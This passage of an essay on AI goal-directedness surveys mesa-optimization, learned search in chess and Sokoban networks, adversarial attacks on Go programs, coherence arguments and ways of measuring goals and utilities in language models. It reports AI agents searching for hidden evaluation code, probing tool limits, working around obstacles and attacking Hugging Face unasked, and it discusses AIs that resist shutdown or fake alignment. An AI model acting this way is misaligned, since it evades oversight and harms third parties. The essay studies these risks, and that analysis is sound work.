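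Their inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, but OpenAI investigated this. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July. Layzell's algorithm had also rewarded whatever scored well, including methods he had not intended. But his circuits could not plan and often stopped working when conditions changed, whereas OpenAI's agents could use what training had reinforced on new tasks, predict what might stop them, and look for a way around it.

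## Hand-built and learned optimizers compared

OpenAI's agents differ from Stockfish in two ways. Programmers wrote Stockfish's search line by line, whereas the agents got most of their abilities from training. Stockfish also plays only chess, whereas the agents can attempt almost any computer task that someone can describe in words. People often run these two differences together, but they are independent:

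| | Narrow (one kind of task) | General (many kinds of task) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Thermostats, classical chess engines such as Deep Blue | Almost nothing |
| Learned | AlphaZero and similar game players | Language-model agents |

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself. Leela Chess Zero and the Go program KataGo follow the same design.

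Nobody has written a program by hand that works well across many kinds of task, and the general systems people have today came from training. The nearest thing to a hand-built general system is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable theory of its surroundings, but no computer could run it. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot also seems to count as a hand-built general system, since its designers state its goal explicitly and it can model the world well enough to keep people from unplugging it.

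An argument that goes from a thermostat to a language-model agent therefore changes both how the system is made and how wide its reach is. Learned game players change only the first, so experiments on them help to show what learning does by itself. Learning doesn't widen a system's reach. A self-taught chess player still has only chess moves to choose from, so it has no more reason than Stockfish to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

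Generality is also different from skill. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on the same list, but reports no known case of a language model reaching competition level by reasoning in words.

Chess engines can also be partly hand-built and partly learned. Stockfish combines a hand-written search with a learned evaluation. AlphaZero learns much more, but its search method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, is also hand-written. Its network identifies promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows promising moves to a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate, and uses it to update the scores of the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a *visit*, and the number of visits measures the amount of search.

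### What training adds

When people train a whole player, they write a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the network's weights to raise it, but they don't write the rules the finished network follows. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the purpose a system is trained for from the goal it pursues, if it has one.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the *base optimizer* and the measure it optimizes the *base objective*. If the trained network itself searches for outputs that score well on some measure, it is a *learned optimizer*, or *mesa-optimizer*, and that measure is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The learned optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

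Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy of evolution, which selects roughly for success in passing on genes. Plants do well by this measure through inherited rules of thumb. Humans can also plan, and some plan not to have children. The researchers don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but it shows how a process that selects for one thing can produce a planner with a different goal.

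They also give a toy example. Suppose someone trains an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. Two objectives fit this training equally well:

> Base objective: 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise
>
> Alternative: 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise

If the doors in the training mazes are always red, more practice in those mazes can't show whether an agent has learned to seek doors or red things, because both goals earn the same score every time. If someone then paints the doors blue and adds some red objects, the agent may still go to the doors. Or it may find its way expertly to the red objects, in which case its skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. Hubinger and colleagues call this second kind of agent *pseudo-aligned*.

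A hand-built system can also pursue the wrong thing, as the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor did. Hubinger and colleagues use *outer alignment* for the task of closing the gap between what people want and the objective they write. *Inner alignment* means closing a further gap, between the training objective and the one a learned optimizer pursues. An engineer can find the thermostat's mistake by reading its design, but a learned optimizer's mesa-objective is not written in its code, so programmers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or internal workings.

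### Whether the definition is too narrow

Some readers objected that this definition leaves out systems that could go wrong in the same way. In an online discussion, one argued that people hardly qualify as learned optimizers, because they seldom compare plans against an explicit goal, and that treating them as if they did would lead to bad predictions.

Another participant answered with an example of three prisoners. Alice spends every waking moment on her escape. Carol has no plans to escape, though she would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour watching the guards and planning his escape. Bob's life is much more like Carol's, but as a security risk he is closer to Alice. If the prison has five independent barriers and each fails 10% of the time, all five will fail together by chance only once in 100,000 (0.1⁵). That is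 good protection against Carol, but Bob will try to make all five fail at once.

This is a good reply to the claim that a system must search all the time to be dangerous. A further objection is that a system needn't search at all to be dangerous. On this view, the danger depends on whether its skill carries over to new situations while its goal does not. Its goal here is whatever goal best predicts its behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance.

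The choice of definition affects which remedies people try. If the danger comes from an explicit objective, researchers might find it among the network's weights and check it, but there may be no such objective to find if the goal is only a pattern in a large collection of habits. An advantage of the narrow definition is that people can test part of it by looking for a search inside a trained network. Chess is a convenient place to start because people have written chess engines by hand and know what a search looks like.

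### Search absorbed during training

A system can also benefit from search without searching when it acts. The researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes *direct optimization*, which works out a new answer for each problem, from *amortized optimization*, which uses a previously learned function to map the problem directly to an answer. With more computing time, a direct optimizer can search further, and it may find an answer unlike any it has given before. An amortized optimizer answers quickly, improves mainly through more training, and depends more heavily on what its training data covered. Many systems do both. For example, KataGo trains its network to imitate the results of its own tree search, and the improved network then gives later searches better suggestions.

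Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could learn to reproduce the results of Stockfish's search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 assess each legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They trained networks with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. Their program gets the network's estimate for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

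The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training estimates. It could not have solved that many from memory, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

It did much worse against other programs on Lichess, with a rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost games that programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, or that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, they also measured what search adds to a network that already plays well:

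| Player | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela's move-choosing network | 2292 | 2858 |

Leela's 566-point gap means that the version without search should score about 4% on average against the version with it.

The network also had trouble finishing games it had almost won. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Stockfish's search distinguishes the two, but the training data labelled both as a 100% chance of winning, so the network was not trained to prefer the quicker mate. It also had no record of its previous moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. When the top five moves all looked certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check them and choose one, so the grandmaster rating includes a little search from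 Stockfish.

Even without this help, the program scores about 30 moves and keeps the best, which is a search one move deep. A network can skip that step by outputting a move directly. Ruoss and colleagues tried this with a smaller network, which solved 65.7% of puzzles when it output moves directly and 83.3% when it scored them. Much of the difference is probably because the scoring version had more training examples.

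In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024) built networks to play strongly rather than to imitate Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks play better than their own at a similar size and use less computation.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A program with no search in its code may still have learned to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's move-choosing network does this. The researchers removed the tree search and ran the network once per position. Each of the network's 15 layers has a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, which makes it easier to locate information about a particular move.

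They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to a square where Black has to capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the rook move before it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- Swapping information: they made a small change to each puzzle that made a different first move best. They then copied the numbers for one square from the network's run on the changed puzzle into its run on the original. Doing this at one layer for the square where the rook would land typically had the effect of cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most sensitive of the remaining squares gave a cut only from 50% to about 37%. (This leaves out the changed square and the knight's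 destination, which would matter with or without look-ahead.)
- Cutting a connection: one part of the network often carries information from the rook's destination to the knight's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, was enough in over 10% of puzzles to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- Reading the move: they trained a simple program to predict the rook move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a network with random weights.

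Together these findings are strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. They don't establish that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. The researchers also chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same kind of network considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly from one position to another. This behavior is closer to search. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences about moves can override its look-ahead. Finding search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict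 what the network will do.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer, stronger Leela network that, without tree search, won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

### A learned planner in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of a learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the level impossible to finish.

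*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million steps, on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes. Its designers had not given it a planning procedure or a model that predicts the results of moves, though they had built it to repeat its calculation three times before each step.

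Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might represent a plan by recording two directions for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. They trained a simple classifier to read these directions from the numbers that the network keeps for that square. It predicted the player's later behaviour far better than a similar classifier that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, its predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

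The arrows also changed while the network was calculating. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network replaced a short route that could not work with a longer one that could. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra rounds of calculation, its plans became more accurate. The network became able to solve more levels after such a pause at about the same point in training as the plans appeared.

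To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. The network normally takes the short way. They then altered its internal numbers so that the arrows pointed along the long one. At the most effective layer, it solved the level by the long way in these shares of attempts:

| What they redirected | With the arrows they had found | With random changes of similar size |
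|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This network forms plans, revises some of them and acts on them, although nobody programmed it to do so. It meets more of Hubinger and colleagues' definition than the evidence establishes for Leela, but evidence of an objective is missing. Bush and colleagues looked for plans and did not identify a quantity inside the network that scores routes. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is a set of examples in which it replaced a bad route with a better one. They also leave open whether a more general agent would learn to plan in a more general environment.

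### How superhuman Go programs lose

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, however, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation to train a program that beats it almost every time.

The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It could query the copy's network about any position but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy and trained a second version, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture.

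The second version of the attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program.

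More search made the trick work less often but didn't stop it entirely. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network evaluates rings incorrectly. Ratings don't reflect this weakness because ordinary opponents rarely build the positions that expose it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. The original attack almost stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

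Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences in more detail. One was KataGo's training on ring positions, which had continued. Another was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a *vision transformer*, which might judge large groups better because it combines information from distant parts of the board more directly. They trained new attacks against each defence:

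| Defended program | Visits per move | Wins for a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks were new versions of the ring. Human players see only slight differences between these versions and can easily teach a novice to defend against them all.

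The defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and the attack with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when its opponent used 4,096 visits. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but what the programs learned from one kind of ring didn't reliably carry over to the next. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots as itself.

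These results are a couple of years old, and the most recent KataGo network tested dates from May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such attacks among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-type players, but its own experiments are about solving Go problems. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their work is good evidence that a system with very high average skill can still make gross errors, but weaker evidence about how common this is in other systems.

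### A difference of degree, with practical consequences

Hand-built and learned optimizers differ by degree in how they work. People can write a search by hand, train a network to imitate its results, or train a network that develops its own search, and many systems combine these. If a programmer and a training procedure produced the same algorithm, the two machines would behave identically. Whether a system resists being switched off depends on its algorithm and on what the system can access, so its origin alone doesn't determine whether it will resist.

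Whether an optimizer was hand-built or learned makes a bigger difference to what people know about its algorithm, because learned systems are harder to inspect. Anyone can read Shannon's formula and see that a rook is worth five pawns. Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of selected puzzles to show that a network looks two moves ahead, and they still could not describe its method. Bush and colleagues could read the Sokoban network's plans only because they had guessed correctly what to look for, which was possible because the puzzle is simple. General systems are harder still to inspect, since a language-model agent's goals, if it has any, might take a form that nobody has thought to look for.

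Hand-built systems are brittle too, but an engineer can work out a weakness like the thermostat's from the design. KataGo's weakness was much harder to foresee. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before they trained a program to find it. Such brittleness is little comfort to people worried about a powerful agent, since an agent with blind spots could still do great damage in the situations it handles well.

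KataGo's losses come from misjudging which positions are winning, which is a failure of skill. The red-seeking agent in the maze has a different problem, because it navigates well but goes to the wrong place. None of the chess, Sokoban or Go experiments tested for this second problem, which requires a system that stays competent when conditions change. It is potentially worse than a failure of skill, because a competent system can keep working toward the wrong result. To tell a door-seeking agent from a red-seeking one, someone has to think of testing it with a blue door. For an agent that works on many kinds of task, nobody has a complete list of the differences between training and use that would need a similar test.

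## How consistently a system pursues a goal

The agent in the maze had one goal, either doors or red objects, and pursued it in every maze. Training could also produce a less consistent agent that goes to red objects in most mazes, goes to doors in some, and wanders in the rest. An observer would conclude that it tends to go to red objects. But arguments that an AI will gather resources or resist shutdown depend on the stronger assumption that the system will take any available action that serves its goal.

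Suppose a home controller runs the heater and the windows and can order fuel. It closes the windows on cold nights and keeps the house near 20 degrees all winter. One January the fuel tank is almost empty, and the controller orders nothing because its training never covered an empty tank. It has a strong tendency to keep the house warm, but it misses an easy opportunity to do so.

### Pseudo-agents

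Grace builds one of her main counterarguments on this difference. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, and a utility maximizer always takes the action that scores highest on one such function, given its beliefs. For many utility functions, a maximizer has reason to control anything that would give it leverage, which could be almost everything. But a system can bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Grace calls machines that push toward goals without being utility maximizers *pseudo-agents*.

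By this definition, people and all real goal-seeking machines are pseudo-agents, because exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform. The label is therefore not reassuring by itself. How worrying a system is depends on where it falls on the spectrum that Grace draws from a thermostat to a builder of mining empires. She thinks humans may not be very far along it but already resemble utility maximizers enough to be alarming. She also doubts that a single spectrum can represent all the differences between systems, since a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may be separate from how consistent it is now.

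Grace uses the term *weak pseudo-agents* for systems that make an outcome much more likely but resemble maximizers even less than humans do. They don't look for new ways to reach the outcome or modify themselves to pursue it more reliably. A household robot made of if-then rules is an example. Grace sees no pressure on it to become more consistent, unless some of its rules happen to lead it to change itself.

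Companies might prefer goal-directed systems to weak pseudo-agents because they can give a goal-directed system an objective and leave more of the strategy to it. But if maximizers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause their owners many smaller unpleasant surprises. Grace points out that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. An AI that manages Walmart's profits might plan and forecast like a person in that job, without ever considering how to manipulate everybody's brains.

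Grace wrote this in August 2022, when she guessed that training mostly produced something like the reflex robot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly more than that, but they did not behave like a single consistent maximizer either, because some of them read about the attack and left. Nobody had asked for the attack, so training can produce more goal-seeking than buyers want, which weakens any argument that predicts how systems will behave from what buyers want.

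### The coherence argument

Some people think that pseudo-agents are unstable and that capable ones will become more like maximizers. Their main reason is that inconsistent preferences can make a system lose things it values. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with a pear, it will pay a cent to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to get the pear back. It then has the fruit it started with and three cents less. A trader can repeat this process, which philosophers call a *money pump*, until the agent runs out of money.

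When outcomes are uncertain, the consistent alternative is to maximize expected utility:

> expected utility of an option = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability × utility)

The full argument has three steps. First, theorems show that an agent that does not act as if it maximizes expected utility is liable to choose *dominated strategies*, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Second, sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies. Third, they will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defended a version of this reasoning against Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour fits some objective chosen after the fact.

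A force toward coherence can still be weak or slow. In her later essay, Grace says that how fast a given system would become more coherent and how much coherence would be dangerous are empirical questions. She adds that a system's attempts to repair itself may fail. Suppose it ranks apples above bananas, bananas equal to oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. If it detects a conflict about oranges and pears and responds by ranking them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

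In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. He finds that none of the theorems people cite states the claim required for this step. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four conditions, but it does not mention dominated strategies. The *complete class theorem* covers dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the four conditions.

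Thornley focuses on one of these conditions, *completeness*, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still be unable to choose if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximizer.

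A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar and trades both for the album, since it has no preference either way. It then trades the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump aimed at completeness and never makes it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences don't run in circles, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

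Several critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since many theorems link avoiding some mistake to some kind of consistency. That is a fair complaint about his title, but it doesn't defend the step he attacked. A more serious reply is that an agent following his policy will gradually come to look as if it has complete preferences, because each choice limits what it will accept later. Thornley agrees that the gaps in its preferences may close this way, but says this could take a very long time or never happen.

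John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why not subagents*, argue that systems with gaps in their preferences will tend to fill them by making commitments in advance. They treat such a system as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. If somebody offers to trade it anchovy now and pepperoni for the anchovy later, vetoing the first trade leaves the committee with mushroom. It would do better by committing beforehand to accept anchovy at least some of the time.

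Thornley replied that an agent that foresees both trades can make them without changing its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee the second trade never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that a far-sighted agent may not know which offers it will get, and that small, fully known sequences of trades are a poor model of the world. Thornley then extended his rule to uncertain offers by having the agent estimate their probabilities.

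Thornley seems to be right that no theorem shows that a capable agent must have complete preferences. But he concedes that an agent may also have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, because filling one would not lead it to choose anything it now considers worse. This is a problem for his hope of using such gaps to design agents that people can shut down. He also accepts that a designer or a forward-looking training process might fill the gaps for reasons other than the agent's.

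Coherence also implies less than the argument concludes. A chess engine searching to a fixed depth gives each position a number, so its preferences about chess are complete and free of cycles, yet it doesn't try to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

### Clean and messy goals

The chess engine's objective is also separate from its search, so a programmer can make it play to lose by changing only a sign. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* calls this kind of arrangement *clean goal-directedness*, in which one part of the system contains the goal and the rest is general machinery for pursuing whatever goal that part contains. In *messy goal-directedness*, the system's behaviour comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills.

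Carlsmith connects messiness with "sphex-ish" behaviour, named after a wasp known for repeating a routine when it no longer makes sense. A sphex-ish system appears to pursue a goal but stops promoting it when its circumstances change a little. He puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar.

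More capable systems don't always pursue goals more cleanly. Explicit reasoning about means and ends helps across a wide range of tasks, which Carlsmith considers one of the strongest reasons to expect less sphex-ish AI. But habit can work better when a system must act quickly within a narrow range of tasks. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Since all real minds have limited resources and experience, he expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain messy to some extent.

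Messiness matters most for arguments that depend on a system's goal changing while its skill stays the same. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm: Fred, who loves the work, and Bob, who hates cruelty to animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because the feelings that make up his values also affect how he handles the animals. If an AI's values and skills were similarly tangled, a small adjustment in training might not be enough to replace its goal, and an AI that only pretended to share its trainers' goals might perform worse than one that really did.

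Carlsmith does not think messy systems are safe, again citing people, who are messy and seek power anyway. But he lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided. One such confusion would be to assume that opaque neural networks behave like textbook maximizers.

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) suggests thinking of goals as *goal-models* rather than utility functions. A goal-model resembles a world-model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo admits that the idea is still rough, because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is either. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can score any possible world, usually by simple features such as how much people consume. An architect with a goal-model of a cathedral knows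 in detail how its parts should fit together, but may not be able to say whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another.

A thermostat's set point could be the simplest example of an ideal that a system steers toward. It has the same units as the temperature reading, and the thermostat works to reduce the difference between the two. But a simple thermostat contains nothing that ranks a room at 15 degrees against one at 26. If advanced agents also steer toward a detailed ideal, they may not rank many of the outcomes far from it against each other, which would be similar to Thornley's preferential gaps.

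Ngo applies Demski's distinction between selection and control here. A chief executive can steer a company along a steady path, but a high-school student who wants to become one is too far from that goal to steer toward it, and has to select among plans. Ngo then suggests that people make such selections to maintain an idea of who they are, so the outermost process may be control. One commenter objected that choosing a career was already control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. Another asked where these identities come from, and was told that they build on earlier identities and ultimately on whatever the brain once rewarded.

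Another commenter described a working machine that pursues a goal without a utility function, and it is a clear case of a pseudo-agent. Researchers train a *decision transformer* to predict recorded behaviour, such as the moves and results of many Atari games. To make it play, they give it a win as the game's result and have it predict the next move. It plays reasonably well and needs little computation. But it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win, because it predicts what winners would do, and that may be a different move.

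### Measuring goal-directedness on a thermostat

If consistency comes in degrees, one would like to measure it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's intentional stance. A system is goal-directed toward an objective to the extent that the assumption that it pursues that objective helps to predict what it does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*:

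> goal-directedness = the highest average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions)]

They illustrate it with a mouse that can go toward some cheese or away from it, and the same calculation works for a simple thermostat:

1. Describe the situation. The room is too cold half the time and too warm half the time, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off. (This leaves out the dead band.)
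2. Choose an objective. Give 1 point if the temperature then moves toward the setting, and −1 if it moves away.
3. Work out what an agent with this objective would do at each level of competence. For each average score, take the most random behaviour that would earn it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. Here that means making the right choice with some probability q.
4. Find the q that best predicts the actual thermostat, and subtract the result for someone who predicts by tossing a coin.

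Suppose worn contacts make the thermostat choose correctly only 80% of the time. The best prediction is q = 0.8, and its average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The coin's average is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the difference is 0.19.

| Thermostat | Correct choices | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 100% | 0.69 |
| Worn contacts | 80% | 0.19 |
| Switching at random | 50% | 0 |
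| Wired backwards | 0% | 0.69 |

The thermostat with its wires reversed gets the maximum score because its behavior is as predictable from the objective as a correctly wired thermostat's, but in the opposite direction. For readers who find this odd, MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score.

A working thermostat gets the highest score possible for one choice between two actions. The limit rises with the number of actions, so a chess engine that finds the only winning move among 30 scores ln 30, or 3.4. In bits, that is 4.9, the same as its score for optimization power. If two of the 30 moves won, its score would drop to ln 15, or 2.7, because success would be weaker evidence that it was trying to win.

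MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, the optimal agent's score for the true objective fell. Its score stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the objective that best predicted its behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only goal squares.

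The choice of objective matters for the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor. That room never gets above 17 degrees, so a system trying to bring the room to 20 degrees would leave the heater on. If this thermostat has the heater on half the time, it scores 0 for the room's temperature but still scores 0.69 for the reading. The measure can show that the device tracks the reading, but only if someone thinks to test the reading as a possible target. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that people tested the wrong target. The opposite mistake is to test a system's own actions as the target, which makes every predictable system look perfectly goal-directed. For that reason, they see little point in computing a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

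The score also doesn't account for opportunities outside the situations and actions included in the calculation, so the home controller that never ordered fuel could get full marks for its use of the heater. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can change when conditions do, and they leave to future work the problem of separating true goals from ones that only fit the usual conditions.

### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

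Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the difficulty is more fundamental than the choice of test. They first consider the mouse's grid without any cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse searching desperately looks the same as one wandering about. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is again as good as any plan. Similarly, a thermostat connected to a heater without fuel switches exactly as before, but its score falls to 0 because its choices no longer affect the room.

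Rajcic and Søgaard say that such technical problems would be easy to fix. One remedy, proposed by others, is to find out what an agent is capable of and then how fully it uses that capability. Rajcic and Søgaard consider it harder to say what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Each added detail makes a slightly different goal, and ordinary behaviour may fit them all.

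They also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do and what the other expects it to do. The measure assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically, and the computation required by methods that drop this assumption grows exponentially. They argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter, because a researcher who trains a program to recognize goals in a network's internal numbers has already decided which examples count as goals. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

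That conclusion seems right, but the scores are still useful. The lamp test compares two specific hypotheses about one thermostat and scores them differently. Someone who worries that an AI is pursuing its reward instead of its task can make the same kind of comparison without settling what a goal is in general. The second mouse is a bigger problem, because an AI that people are trying to supervise is in the same position.

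### Evidence from language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

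They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts:

> probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ turns a difference into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better such predictions fit the model's actual choices, the more it resembles an agent with stable preferences in how it chooses.

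The fit improved as models became more capable. For the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the apple, banana and pear. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight ways to choose between the outcomes in three pairs are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In small scenarios, their ratings of situations better matched how likely each situation was to lead to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

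Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which the models' strong preferences had reversed, but say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. Larger models were strongly averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

The low rate of cycles is impressive, but it was measured on short questions, with answers averaged over repeated trials. Averaging hides some inconsistency, since a model that always picked whichever option came first would count as indifferent. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own top-rated outcome a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than in others, but it may deny this preference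 when asked directly. Stating a preference is also easier than acting on it over a long task. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on this method and treats the finding as established, so it doesn't test the finding separately.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at how models fail when they have work to do. It divides a model's errors over repeated attempts at the same task into *bias*, the part that recurs every time, and *variance*, the part that differs from one attempt to the next:

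> average squared error = bias² + variance

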